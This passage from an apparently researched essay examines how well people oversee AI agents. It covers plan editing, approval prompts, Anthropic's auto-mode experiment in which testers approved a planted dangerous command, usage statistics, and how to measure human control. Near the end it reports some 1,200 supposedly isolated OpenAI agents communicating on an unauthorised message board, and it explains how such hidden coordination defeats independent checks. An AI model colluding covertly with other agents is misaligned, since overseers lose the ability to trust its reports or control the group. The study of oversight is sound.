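| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Actions only | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan only | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and actions | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The currency task called for two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. Splitting the step solved the problem. People who could change only the actions might notice that a transaction was missing, but they had no command to add it. In the alarm task the plan was correct, and editing it made the results worse. In the trip task the plan was also correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could change the agent's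 actions did better, but more than three quarters of them still got a wrong result.

Participants trusted the currency plan far too much. Among those who couldn't edit it, 80% to 89% said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome, but it never did. Similar shares trusted the plan for the credit card payment. He and colleagues count this as misplaced trust because the plan had flaws, which seems harsh, since the agent completed the payment correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

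Taking part in both planning and execution increased participants' workload, and they were less confident in whichever stage they had worked on. Approving a good plan didn't guarantee a correct result. The agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was of the highest quality, or about a third.

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when they published. Newer agents make fewer mistakes in tasks this simple, so we can learn little about them from the percentages. The pattern may still hold, and could even get worse. If people's edits fix bad plans but damage good ones, editing helps less overall as bad plans become rarer.

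*Cocoa* (2024) tested a closer form of collaboration with 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Its agent put an editable plan into the researcher's project document. The researcher could change a step, take it over, or correct its output before the agent continued. Each participant also used an ordinary chat window running the same underlying agent.

Participants rated Cocoa as easier to steer than the chat version, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 (*p* = 0.005). Their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, or about 33%. They spent 15% of the session improving the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with 3% with the chat version, and 34% inspecting it, compared with 54%.

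That shift looks like more control, because people changed the work instead of only reading it. But less time spent inspecting could also mean they checked less, and the study didn't measure how many errors they caught. Most participants assigned every step to the agent, including those Cocoa had given participants by default. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there was too little time to do the steps personally. Seven participants then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and found it especially helpful for finding and combining research papers.

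### Approving steps and noticing errors

An agent that asks permission for everything is tiring to use, so designers have to choose which actions need approval. In Magentic-UI, the developer marks each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling never does, and clicking a button might. A language model decides whether to ask in doubtful cases. The user therefore has authority only over the actions that the developer or the model has selected for approval.

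Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, working on three tasks at the same time. They wanted to approve payments, but half of them found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Several asked for an option to change the plan at that point, in addition to approving or refusing. Many preferred to let tasks run in the background. One said that watching the whole time would defeat the purpose, while another, after looking away, had trouble working out what the agent had done.

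Some participants noticed errors and let them pass. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was probably good enough. Another realised that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, which could have made the answer wrong, and trusted it anyway. Accepting five recipes is a reasonable use of authority, since the person knew about the gap and didn't mind. The aquarium case is more worrying because the participant had a good reason for doubt and didn't act on it, but the two cases would look the same in a log of approvals.

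*Magentic-UI* also reports a large improvement in task success, but with a simulated user. The researchers gave a language model extra information about 162 test questions and let the agents ask it for help. The share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agents asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agents failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks, so part of the gain may come from those answers. Because the simulated user never got bored or distracted, the result shows how useful good advice can be but not how often a person would give it.

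Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a much larger test of how well people catch a dangerous action. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, without knowing what was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of "auto mode", in which a separate program evaluates each command.

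| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check on the software. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

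Bainbridge described the same problem for people who watch machines. A person who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully. Paid testers may also have been less careful than developers working on their own files, who have more to lose. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop within a session, because the stakes were the same at the beginning.

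Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default for most subscribers. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, agreed that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't make them safe, but pointed to the 11% of commands that auto mode would have let through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic also reported fewer harmful actions under auto mode in real use. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it used sessions that a safety system had flagged, and people with different habits and tasks may choose different modes.

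Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, explains that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Auto mode lets the developer spend that attention on setting limits beforehand and judging the result. This resembles Miller's delegation, provided that the developer understands the limits and can change them.

### What usage records show

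Many experienced users had already stopped approving each step before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

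Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and a good supervisor of vehicles would do the same. But the two figures are connected, because users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption, while users who have turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if experienced users were no more attentive than before.

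In about 32% of interruptions, the person supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had already received enough help. People caught a mistake in only some of these interruptions, and the figures exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

The agent often stopped by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This means the person doesn't have to watch constantly, but it works only if the agent recognises that it has a problem, a weakness it shares with robotaxis that request help. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

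People seemed less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's service for companies building their own agents, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. The true figures may differ, because Claude made these classifications and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Approving each action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows, as it does with a fleet of agents.

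Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. These users know the agent unusually well, though, and could get help from the people who built it.

### Involvement is not control

Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 appear to show high automation together with a large human role. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

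The 88% figure shows that the lab's engineers were still busy, but not how much they controlled. It counts an engineer who redesigned a change the same as one who answered a single question from the agent. The other 12% didn't necessarily lack control, because an engineer may have set strict limits beforehand or reviewed the code afterwards. An agent that keeps getting stuck needs more human involvement than one that follows instructions well, even though the better agent gives the engineer more influence over the result.

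Liu and Xu make a similar distinction, writing that meaningful human control is more than the right to operate a system. Anthropic's experiment shows that full human involvement does not ensure control. Every tester had to decide whether to allow the dangerous command, and 86% of them approved it.

The amount of code that AI writes is an equally poor measure. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quoted Google's chief executive as calling the company's earlier figure of 75% "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code. He also reported a one-third reduction in rollbacks, in which developers restore an earlier version of a program after finding problems. The rollback rate is closer to a measure of outcomes, but it doesn't separate the effect of better agents from that of careful engineers. To separate them, a company could plant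 known faults in a random sample of changes and record who caught them and how quickly.

The distinction will matter more as AI takes a larger part in developing its successors. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reported that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, promised to keep human oversight of that process because of concerns about losing control. Counting the changes that people touched would not be enough to show whether the lab had kept that promise.

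### Agents that coordinate with one another

A person who understands each agent may still not understand what a large group of them is doing. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. An operator who believed the agents were working separately would have misunderstood the group as a whole, however closely they followed any one agent.

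The number of possible links between agents grows much faster than the number of agents. Twelve search aircraft form 66 pairs, while 1,200 agents form 719,400. No operator could watch that many pairs, so software would have to record the messages and flag unexpected contacts or groups. For a large team, the observability that coactive design requires has to include which agents are in contact and what they pass on.

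Vehicles usually share a narrower range of information than software agents do. The aircraft in the decentralised planner's auctions exchanged bids for tasks, so their designers knew what kind of information passed between them. Agents that write ordinary language can exchange almost anything, including advice on getting around a restriction. Each message might look harmless to someone who reviews one agent at a time, and stopping an agent doesn't withdraw what it has already told the others.

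Hidden communication between agents can make their checks look more reliable than they are. Suppose three agents examine the same piece of code, and each misses a certain fault 10% of the time. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if they work independently, but 10% of the time if two of them copy the first one's answer. In both cases the operator sees three agents that agree, and can tell the cases apart only with a record of the agents' communication.
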